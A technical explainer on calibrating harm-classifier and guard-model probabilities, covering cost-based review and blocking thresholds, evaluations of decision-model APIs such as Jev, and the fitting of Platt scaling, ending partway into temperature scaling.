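# Calibrating classifier probabilities for safety-critical decisions: Platt scaling, temperature scaling and re-checking after model updates

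## Classifier scores, probabilities and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that check messages sent to a chatbot for harmful content. Most classifiers compute a number for each input, called the score, and then apply a rule that turns the score into an action. Sometimes the score is an accurate probability, so that a message with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being harmful, but often it is not. Probability calibration deals with how closely scores match observed frequencies and how to correct them when they don't.

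Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the problem of calibration back to weather forecasting and reprint a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain. That is 53%, so the forecasts in this range were a little low.

Suppose a chat service runs a harm classifier on every message. The service lets messages with low scores through, sends those with middling scores to a human reviewer (escalation), and blocks those with high scores. Choosing among these three outcomes by score is called routing. Real services work in much the same way. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment and self-harm, and suggests using the scores to filter content or send it to review. It tells developers to treat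 the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

### From logits to probabilities

Before anything lands between 0 and 1, a classifier usually produces a raw number with no upper or lower limit. In a neural network this number is the logit, because training treats it as the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Even odds, p = 0.5, give a logit of 0. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of ln 9, about 2.20. At 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1 and the logit is about 4.60. So the step from 0.9 to 0.99, which looks small as a probability, is slightly larger in logits than the step from 0.5 to 0.9. The sigmoid function runs the conversion backwards:

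sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has a very simple design. A logistic regression computes a raw score, called a logit, the sigmoid function turns it into a harm probability, and the filter blocks the prompt if the probability reaches a set value. The sigmoid turns a logit of 2 into 0.88 and a logit of 4 into 0.98. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two common corrections, adjust the logit before it goes through the sigmoid.

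When there are more than two possible labels, the softmax function takes one logit per label and divides each exponential by the sum of them all:

softmax(z)ₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2 for "harmless", 1 for "harassment" and 0 for "self-harm" into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two labels, the softmax probability of one label equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other label's logit.

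That equivalence matters for guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Many of them are language models that answer in words, so their answers contain no obvious score. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) get a probability by applying softmax to only the logits of the label words, for example "safe" and "unsafe". If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 higher than the logit for "safe", the probability of unsafe is about 0.95.

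Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is a poor fit when a message can be both fraudulent and threatening. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier with 14 independent scores, one per harm category, so each category is a separate two-class problem.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability, because the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses a risk score from 0 to 100 that measures severity and is not presented as a probability. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests because they believed those services' scores could not simply be read as probabilities. By contrast, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores that the company had calibrated to reflect the likelihood of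 a match. Checking whether that calibration holds for a given service's traffic requires labelled messages.

### Thresholds, errors and prevalence

A threshold is the score at which the action changes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does.

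The chat service has two thresholds, one for review and one for blocking. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, published a variant with actual numbers. Their guard sorts Bangla prompts into unsafe, safe and "safe-sensitive", meaning delicate but harmless. It refuses a prompt if the probability of unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise it marks the prompt for review if the highest of the three probabilities is 0.55 or less, and lets the rest through. A prompt with 0.40 for unsafe, 0.35 for safe and 0.25 for safe-sensitive goes to review, while one with 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 passes. (No person read the review pile in their experiments: the system returned a fixed refusal or a request for clarification.)

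For the chat service, a positive case is a harmful message. A false positive is a harmless message that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and adds false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags:

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

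The denominator contains only harmless messages, so this rate doesn't measure how many of the flags are correct. That depends on prevalence, the share of harmful messages in the whole stream, which can be tiny in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent.

Ovalle and colleagues set a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe requests on their own benchmark, where their classifier catches 78.6% of harmful ones. If it had the same rates on one million requests, of which 0.05% were harmful, it would catch 393 of the 500 harmful requests and also flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 128 would be right. If half of the million were harmful, 94% of the flags would be right at the same threshold. This calculation doesn't describe an actual product, because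 the benchmark rates and the 0.05% share come from different systems and different kinds of harm, but any detector of rare events faces the same problem. OpenAI compares it to medical screening, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

### What calibration requires

A two-class classifier is calibrated if, for every score s, the share of positives among the cases with that score is s:

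P(harmful | score = s) = s

The scikit-learn Python library's guide, *Probability calibration*, gives the example that about 80% of the cases a well-calibrated classifier scores close to 0.8 should be positive. Calibration describes groups of cases. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single message is either harmful or harmless, so a score of 0.7 for it is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. A classifier is overconfident when its scores are more extreme than the observed frequencies, and Liu and colleagues found that tendency in the guard models they tested.

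With more than two labels, "calibrated" can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which. Confidence calibration concerns only the label with the highest probability. Among cases where that probability is 0.7, the label should be correct 70% of the time. Classwise calibration applies the two-class definition to each label separately. Full multiclass calibration is stricter and requires that, among all cases with the same list of probabilities, the labels occur in those proportions.

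A classifier with perfect confidence calibration can still underestimate a dangerous class. Suppose it gives each of 100 messages the same probabilities: 0.7 harmless, 0.2 harassment and 0.1 self-harm. Of these messages, 70 are harmless, 10 are harassment and 20 are about self-harm. The top label is right 70% of the time, so confidence calibration is perfect, but self-harm is twice as common as predicted. Lane makes the general point that full multiclass calibration could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

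Lane also describes classwise calibration as more restrictive than confidence calibration. That is usually true, but Silva Filho and colleagues constructed an exception with 40 cases:

| Cases | Probabilities for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Actual number of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

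Label 1 has probability 0.4 in 20 cases and is correct in 8 of them. In the other 20, it has probability 0.3 and is correct in 6. Labels 2 and 3 also pass, so the classifier is classwise calibrated. But in the top two rows the highest probability is 0.4, and the label with that probability is correct in only 7 of 20 cases (35%). If the chat service acts on the probability of self-harm, someone has to check that label's calibration directly.

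### Ranking well and being calibrated

Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, regardless of their numerical values. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that discrimination and calibration are entirely separate properties, and a small example supports their claim.

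Classifier A scores ten messages, two of them harmful. It gives both harmful messages 0.51 and all eight harmless ones 0.49. It ranks every harmful message above every harmless one, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. But the scores are very poor probabilities, because none of the messages at 0.49 are harmful and all of those at 0.51 are. If the service blocked at 0.8 instead, it would block nothing. Petersen and colleagues call a model like this "maximally miscalibrated", which is slightly overstated, since a model that gave 0 to every harmful message and 1 to every harmless one would be worse calibrated.

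Classifier B gives every message a score of 0.2, and exactly 20% of the messages are harmful. B is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, under the existing calibration measures it examines, replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never increases the measured error. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is useful.

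Of the two, A is much the better one to own. A function that maps 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would repair it completely, and such a function, fitted after training, is a calibration map. Nothing of the sort can rescue B. As *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) puts it, "Discrimination is the hard part": a map that takes only the score and preserves its order cannot add discriminatory power that the model lacks. (Maps that also use other features of the case can change the ranking.)

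### Log loss and the Brier score

Two standard penalties grade probabilities case by case. Write p for the predicted probability of harm, y for the outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and N for the number of cases:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Silva Filho and colleagues use Brier's original version, which sums over all classes, so with two classes it is twice as large as the binary version. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a classifier gives a harmless message a 0.99 probability of being harmful, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. A probability of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite.

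Both penalties are strictly proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest only when the classifier reports the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the classifier reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q.

Log loss and Brier score both measure more than calibration. On the ten messages, A, which ranks perfectly, has a log loss of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24, while B, which is useless, does better on both, with 0.50 and 0.16. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a decomposition that explains why, splitting the penalty into calibration loss, the gap between scores and frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different outcomes. A's penalty is entirely calibration loss, while B's is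 entirely refinement loss. This is also why, according to scikit-learn, a model with a lower Brier score may still be worse calibrated. Measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) are meant to isolate the gap between scores and frequencies.

### Training, calibration and test sets

Developers normally divide their labelled messages into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training set, fit the calibration map on the calibration set, and measure the finished system on the test set. In papers, the calibration set is often part of the "development" or "validation" data.

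The first two need to be separate because a classifier does better on messages it trained on than on new ones. On the training messages, a score of 0.9 might go with harm 99% of the time, so a calibration map fitted to them would raise that score. The scikit-learn documentation describes the result as a bias towards 0 and 1, which is overconfidence on new traffic.

Keeping the test set separate guards against a similar overestimate of performance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one partly fits the choice to the quirks of that sample. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports thresholds optimised on the evaluation data itself, and so presents them as exploratory. Hassan and Hossain were stricter and used separate sets of prompts, with 1,664 for training, 348 for calibration and choosing thresholds, and 354 for testing.

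Using separate sets does not make the data realistic, however. In Hassan and Hossain's test set, 204 of the 354 prompts (58%) are unsafe, which is sensible for a benchmark but probably very different from ordinary traffic. Probabilities calibrated at that prevalence will generally be too high where harm is rare.

### Model updates and changes in the data

A model update is any change to the model that produces the scores, such as retraining it, fine-tuning it on new examples, compressing it so that it needs less computing power, or replacing it with a new version. Moving a threshold is not a model update, because the scores stay the same. The model behind a service can be updated without any change to the service's own code. For example, OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies built on the category scores "may need recalibration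 over time".

The incoming data can also change even when the model doesn't. Harmful messages become more or less common, users pick up new slang, or someone circulates a new trick for getting past the filter. Because false-positive rates in production may also differ from those on the benchmark, Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. The definition of harm can change too. OpenAI expects its prevalence estimates to shift as it refines its categories, regardless of any change in what users write.

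Any of these can cause calibration drift, the loss of agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A stored sample of old messages helps distinguish them. If the new model gives those messages different scores, the update is at least part of the cause. If the scores are identical and the old labels are still correct, the cause is probably in the new traffic.

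## When an escalation or routing decision needs calibrated probabilities

The team running the chat service has to set two thresholds. If it can quantify how bad each mistake is, and the scores are calibrated, it can calculate the thresholds with a few lines of algebra. With uncalibrated scores, the same calculation gives the wrong thresholds, although a team with enough labelled messages can often find good ones by trial and error.

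### Thresholds from costs

Suppose for now that the service can only allow or block. Write C_FN for the cost of allowing a harmful message (a false negative) and C_FP for the cost of blocking a harmless one (a false positive), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Now take all the messages with a calibrated probability p of being harmful. Allowing them costs p × C_FN per message on average, because a share p of them are harmful. Blocking them costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

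(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, false positives are four times as bad as false negatives, which raises the threshold to 0.8. For the chat service, allowing a harmful message is worse than blocking a harmless one. If it scores the first error at 20 and the second at 10, it should block any message whose probability of being harmful is at least 10/30, or 0.33.

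Calibration describes groups of messages, not single ones, but that is enough here, because the service treats all messages with the same score alike.

Now add human review, at a cost of 1 per message, and assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. The expected costs are:

- allow: 20p
- block: 10(1 − p)
- review: 1

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing a message when p is above 0.05, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when p is below 0.90. So the service should allow messages below 0.05, block those above 0.90 and send the rest to a person. The old threshold of 0.33 no longer matters because it falls within the review range.

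That band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. If C_R is the cost of a review, the band runs from C_R / C_FN to 1 − C_R / C_FP. It narrows as C_R rises and closes when C_R reaches 6.67, where the service is better off with two actions and the single threshold of 0.33.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for character recognition in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's system could reject a character and leave it for other handling instead of classifying it, which is now known as the reject option. In the simplest form of the rule, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of t, and the system should reject whenever its highest class probability is below 1 − t. The chat service's rule is the same idea with unequal penalties for the two errors.

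Reviewers also make mistakes. If they missed one harmful message in ten, a review would cost 1 + 2p on average, and the band would shrink to between about 0.056 and 0.75. The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one because most messages near the upper threshold are harmful, so reviews there are more likely to result in a miss.

### What an overconfident model costs

Suppose the service's classifier is overconfident, and dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 would calibrate it. A message arrives with a raw logit of −4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.018. This is below the 0.05 threshold, so the service allows the message, and the expected loss appears to be 20 × 0.018 = 0.36. But the calibrated logit is −2, which gives a probability of 0.119. The expected loss from allowing the message is therefore 2.38, compared with a loss of 1 for a review.

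| Raw logit | Raw score | Calibrated probability | Action on raw score | Expected cost | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.001 | 0.029 | allow | 0.59 | allow | 0.59 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | allow | 2.38 | review | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | review | 1 | review | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | block | 1.82 | review | 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.953 | block | 0.47 | block | 0.47 |

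The miscalibration changes decisions only for messages that it puts on the wrong side of a threshold, not for those with scores at the extremes or in the middle. Here it takes messages out of the review pile in both directions. An underconfident model sends too many messages to review, which wastes reviewers' time. If the correct temperature were 0.5, a raw score of 0.08 would correspond to a calibrated probability of about 0.0075, and the service would review the message at a cost of 1 when it could have allowed it at an expected cost of 0.15.

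With two classes, temperature scaling can change a classifier's decisions at any fixed threshold other than 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays 0 at any temperature. At a threshold of 0.05, a temperature of 2 moves every message with a raw logit between −5.89 and −2.94 from "allow" to "review".

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so the service could get exactly the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving its thresholds to 0.0028 and 0.988 on the raw scale. It must not change the scores or the thresholds without adjusting the other to match. Suppose a team tuned a threshold of 0.02 on raw scores and then installed a temperature of 2. The equivalent threshold would be 0.125. If the team kept 0.02, the system would flag everything with a raw score above 0.0004, and reviewers would receive noticeably more cases.

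### Services that sell a probability

In September and October 2026, companies began offering products that return probabilities of this kind. TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model, on September 15. The developer supplies some text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Kerner's *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* (2026) describes the rush of competitors that followed, and Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) lists at least twenty that appeared within about four weeks.

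OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, entered public beta on October 6 and became generally available on October 22. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) defines the API's yes/no question type, called a predicate, as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. Microsoft's Decision-1, which Smith (2026) reviewed in October in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, also returns a probability for each fixed answer.

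Some customers already use these numbers much as the chat service would. Box, which stores and manages business documents, classifies files with the Decisions API and sends the lower-confidence ones to reviewers. Datadog, a software monitoring company, scores the risk of commands written by AI agents before it runs them.

A developer might reasonably hope to plug such a probability straight into the cost formula. TypeSafe does advertise Jev's probabilities as calibrated, but independent tests give mixed results:

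- Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%.
- Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked Jev whether passages were relevant to search queries. Of the pairs it scored above 0.9, human assessors had judged only 66% relevant.
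- Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, compared Jev's answers about police crash reports with 2,416 human judgments and found that its probabilities were not extreme enough.
- Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran it on 37 datasets and found that its multiple-choice probabilities were well calibrated, while its yes/no probabilities needed tuned thresholds.

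So the same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that this is unavoidable because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mixtures of email, and Jev gives the same email the same score at both. Suppose 70% of emails with a score of 0.7 are spam at one company. If the odds of spam are ten times lower at the other, and spam and legitimate email each look the same at both companies, only about 19% of emails with that score are spam there. No vendor can fix this without knowing something about each customer's data. Molas advises treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled examples. That seems right, although good calibration on a particular task is still possible, as Deußer and colleagues' results show.

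Developers also need to check which number they are using. Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a "confidence" for multiple-choice questions. According to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), the documented formula for K options is

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With four options and a highest probability of 0.70, Jev's formula gives a confidence of 0.60. Other services may define confidence differently. In *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, Levin (2026) put a yes/no question about a support ticket to Google's Gemini Decision 1, which returned 0.853 for both the probability and the confidence. Jev's formula would have given a confidence of 0.71. A threshold derived from costs applies to the probability, and applying it to the rescaled confidence would set the cutoff at the wrong probability.

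### Six decision models on 100 traces

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six of these models on monitoring an apartment-leasing agent. People had labelled 100 traces (logs of the agent's conversations and actions) as passing or failing, and each model estimated the probability that a trace contained an error, such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a human. The six models were Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions API.

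By default, the services flag a trace when its score is at least 0.50. Husain and Saha noticed people using this default without checking it. Even a model that ranks traces perfectly can catch nothing if the threshold is too high.

They compared the default threshold with thresholds tuned to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that really contain an error) and recall (the share of traces with errors that the model flags). For an automated alerting system, they also wanted precision and recall of at least 80%. Perplexity's model, d1-ultra and OpenAI's API could meet that requirement at some threshold, and OpenAI's API separated good traces from bad ones best. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped those three, but both still fell short of the minimums because a better threshold couldn't make up for weak discrimination.

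Husain and Saha treat calibration as separate from choosing the threshold. They say its purpose is to make the scores better estimates of confidence for someone deciding whether to act on them.

The ranking of the six models is uncertain because it rests on only 100 traces. Even if half of the traces contained errors, a model with 80% recall would have caught 40 of those 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Levin recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 examples of each answer before choosing a threshold, and more when one answer is rare.

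### Why a tuned threshold may be enough

The tuned thresholds in that test worked on raw scores, and there is a good argument that many teams can stop there. If a calibration map preserves the order of the scores, any split of the messages made by a threshold on the calibrated scores can also be made by a threshold on the raw scores. Fitting the map also requires labelled data, which a team could use to choose the threshold directly.

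If the chat service will tolerate a false-positive rate of 5%, it can collect 2,000 harmless messages, sort them by score and set the threshold so that the top 100 are above it. If it wants to catch 95% of harmful messages instead, it can take 200 harmful ones and set the threshold at the highest score that 190 of them reach. Both procedures work even if a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the message is harmful. Unlike Platt scaling and temperature scaling, they also don't assume that the errors follow a particular curve.

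A threshold chosen this way can be more durable than a calibrated probability. If harmful messages become ten times rarer but otherwise look the same, the false-positive rate and recall don't change, but every calibrated probability becomes too high. The share of flags that are correct will still fall, so the threshold may no longer catch enough harmful messages to justify its false positives. A vendor can also keep a scale based on false-positive rates consistent between releases.

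The service can also use this approach to weigh mistakes against reviews. It can assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each review, try many pairs of thresholds on its labelled messages, and keep the pair with the lowest total penalty. This works if the sample has a realistic share of harmful messages or the service reweights it.

Published results partly support this view. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. It ranked them very well, with an AUROC of 0.982. At the default threshold, however, it caught only half of them, with no false alarms. On a dataset of unfair clauses in terms of service, tuning the thresholds on 1,000 separate examples raised F1, pooled over eight types of clause, from 0.50 to 0.75. In its guide to the Decisions API, which Levin quotes, OpenAI tells developers to "Use labeled examples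 from your application to set thresholds". Islam also chose thresholds from measured precision, and estimated that with a 95% precision target, about 58 to 60% of the banking messages could be handled without a person.

When review capacity is fixed, the service may not need a numerical threshold. If its reviewers can read 500 messages a day and it allows everything else, it should send them the 500 with the highest scores. Calibrating the scores with an order-preserving map would not change which 500 it sends.

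Sending the highest-scoring messages to review stops working once the service can also block messages. A review then saves the expected cost of the action the service would otherwise have taken, minus the cost of the review. With the running example's costs, that saving peaks at 5.67 for a message with a probability of 0.33. It falls to 3 at 0.60 and to only 0.5 at 0.85, where blocking is usually right. Reviewing the highest scores would therefore waste most of the budget on messages that the service should simply block. Choosing better requires the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.33, which can be found by calibrating the scores or by locating the equivalent point from labelled data.

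### What calibration adds

Zhuang and colleagues compared the two approaches for deciding how many passages to return for each search query. One method used a single threshold tuned on labelled data from 2019. The other calibrated Jev's probabilities on the same data and then chose, for each query, the cut-off with the highest expected F1. On the 2021 test queries the two nearly tied, with 0.630 for the tuned threshold and 0.638 for the calibrated method. Both did much better than always returning ten passages, which scored 0.506. Calibration may therefore improve decisions very little when there is one fixed goal and a good set of labels. The case for it is stronger when the goal changes or when one set of scores has to serve several purposes.

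**Changed costs.** Suppose reviewers become scarce and a review now costs 2. The service can immediately calculate its new thresholds, 0.10 and 0.80. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a tuned decision rule has to be re-tuned on the data each time costs or class proportions change, while calibration only has to be done once. This advantage is modest if the labelled messages are still available. In Levin's setup, where the labels and the model's probabilities are in the same database table, checking another threshold takes a single query.

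Calibration becomes much more useful when costs vary from message to message. The service might set the cost of exposing a child to a harmful message at 100 instead of 20, which lowers the review threshold for children to 0.01. With calibrated probabilities, it can apply a different cost to every message without tuning a threshold for each one. But the probabilities need to be calibrated for the group in question, because they can be accurate on average over all users and still be too low for children.

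Known changes in prevalence are almost as easy to handle. Suppose the service calibrated its scores on data in which half the messages were harmful, then deploys the classifier where 1% are. If harmful and harmless messages are otherwise unchanged, it can correct each probability by dividing the odds by 99. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.083, so a message on the border of being blocked goes to a reviewer instead.

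A raw score of 0.05 may carry very different risks in different models. Rafe and Das ran Jev and two frontier language models on the same crash reports. One of the language models was calibrated as delivered, but Jev and the other were not, so a single threshold across all three would have let through different levels of risk. Calibrated scores share a scale, which helps when a lightweight guard model passes its uncertain cases to a stronger one, or when the same reviewers have to prioritize messages from several classifiers.

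Calibrated probabilities can be added up to estimate how many messages in a batch are harmful. If 1,000 messages each have a raw logit of −4, the overconfident classifier's raw scores add up to 18 harmful messages, while the calibrated probabilities add up to 119. A service that relied on the raw scores would expect to lose about 360 by allowing all the messages, but would actually lose about 2,380. A tuned threshold alone does not provide a forecast of these totals for a new batch.

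Rafe and Das use calibrated probabilities to plan human review in a similar way. For each kind of event in the crash reports, they calculate how many flagged records a person must read each year to reach a target precision. Jev's original probabilities overstated how common the events were, and recalibrating on the human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

Rounding can limit what a calibration map can recover. Rafe and Das found that Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse for some rare events. The overconfident classifier in the running example has a correct lower threshold of 0.0028 on the raw scale. If it reported only two decimal places, messages just above and just below that threshold would all come back as 0.00. In the banking test, Islam found that Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of messages. Neither a new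 threshold nor a calibration map can distinguish those categories from the others at 0.

The cost formula works only if calibration is good near the thresholds, which good average calibration doesn't guarantee. In Islam's test, answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. It would have been fairly safe to automate the top group, but not to trust the middle one. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Forecasts that are calibrated on average can also give wrong estimates of what a decision rule will cost.

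The reviewer may also know things that the classifier doesn't. Suppose a message has a calibrated probability of 0.30, and the reviewer can see that the same account sent threats yesterday. Of all messages with that score, 30% are harmful, but the share may be much higher among those from accounts that recently sent threats. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that calibrated predictions are not always enough for a decision-maker with extra information to find the best policy. The calibrated score is a sound basis for deciding whether to send the message to the reviewer, but the reviewer shouldn't treat 0.30 as the final estimate.

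## How Platt scaling and temperature scaling are fitted

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both leave the classifier unchanged and fit a curve that turns its scores into probabilities. The fitting uses a set of labelled messages and adjusts two numbers in Platt scaling, or one in temperature scaling, to find the curve with the lowest log loss.

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities from support vector machines. These classifiers draw a boundary between two classes and score each input by its side of the boundary and its distance from it. The scores can be any size, and nothing in the training makes them log-odds. Platt trained the machine as usual and then fitted a sigmoid to its scores:

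P(harmful | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Here f is the score (usually the logit for a neural network), and A is negative when higher scores mean more harm. Many later texts give the same map as sigmoid(af + b), with a = −A and b = −B.

The sigmoid is exactly the right curve if the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance. Suppose harmful messages have a mean score of μ₁, harmless ones have a mean of μ₀, both have variance s², and the prevalence of harm is π. Dividing one normal density by the other gives

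log-odds of harm = ln(π / (1 − π)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)f / s² − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / 2s²

The log-odds are linear in f, so applying the sigmoid gives Platt's curve. Prevalence affects only the intercept. If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain an f² term. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the equal-variance assumption can fail when one class is much rarer than the other, as harmful messages usually are.

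With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless messages in the calibration set, the fit goes like this:

1. Replace each harmful label with the target t = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2), and each harmless label with t = 1 / (N₋ + 2).
2. Start from A = 0 and B = ln((N₋ + 1) / (N₊ + 1)), which gives every message the same probability.
3. Compute each message's probability p and the total log loss, F = −Σ [t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)].
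4. Change A and B so that F falls, and repeat until it can't fall any further.
5. Store A and B, and apply them to every new score.

For a calibration set with 20 harmful messages and 980 harmless ones, the harmful target is 21/22 = 0.955 and the harmless target is 1/982 = 0.001. B starts at ln(981/21) = 3.84, so every message starts with a 0.021 probability of being harmful, close to the 2% prevalence.

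Platt scaling uses smoothed targets instead of 1 and 0 because the scores in a small calibration set can separate the two classes perfectly by chance. Suppose all 20 harmful messages score higher than all 980 harmless ones. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always has a lower loss, so fitting pushes A towards minus infinity and every new message gets a probability near 0 or 1. Smoothed targets prevent this because the loss rises again once the probabilities overshoot them. They are also reasonable estimates. The target for harmful messages here is 21/22, the same value that Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, gives after 20 successes in 20 trials.

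Smoothing affects the rarer class most. With only five harmful messages, their target would be 6/7 = 0.857. If all five had the same score and every harmless message scored lower, the fitted probability at that score would be about 0.86. The chat service blocks above 0.90, so it would send such messages to review instead, which seems sensible given five examples.

For step 4, Platt used a Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which mixes small downhill steps with larger ones based on the curvature of the loss. In 2007, Lin, Lin and Weng pointed out in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that Platt's version may never reach the minimum. They also found a bug in the published pseudo-code, which used one leftover target for every example when it recalculated the loss. They proved that F is convex in A and B, so any local minimum is also a global one, and that it is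 strictly convex unless all the scores are identical. They recommended Newton's method, which solves two linear equations for each step and halves the step until the loss falls enough.

The arithmetic needs some care too. When p is very close to 1, a computer may round it to exactly 1, and then ln(1 − p) is minus infinity. Platt's code replaced the logarithm of zero with −200. Lin and colleagues avoid computing 1 − p at all. Where Af + B is at least 0, they write each message's loss as

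t(Af + B) + ln(1 + exp(−Af − B))

and they use a mirror-image formula where it is negative. They compared the two programs, with the bug fixed, on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On one dataset both reached the same loss. On the other, Platt's version had an average of 589 overflow errors per problem and finished with a slightly higher loss, 158.62 against 157.83.

At the minimum, two sums are zero:

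Σ (t − p) = 0 and Σ f(t − p) = 0

The first equation makes the calibrated probabilities add up to the sum of the targets. In the example that sum is 20.09, and 20 messages were actually harmful. So Platt scaling predicts almost exactly the right total number of harmful messages in the calibration set, whatever the raw scores were.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide every logit by one positive number, the temperature T:

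two classes: p = sigmoid(z / T)

many classes: p = softmax(z / T)

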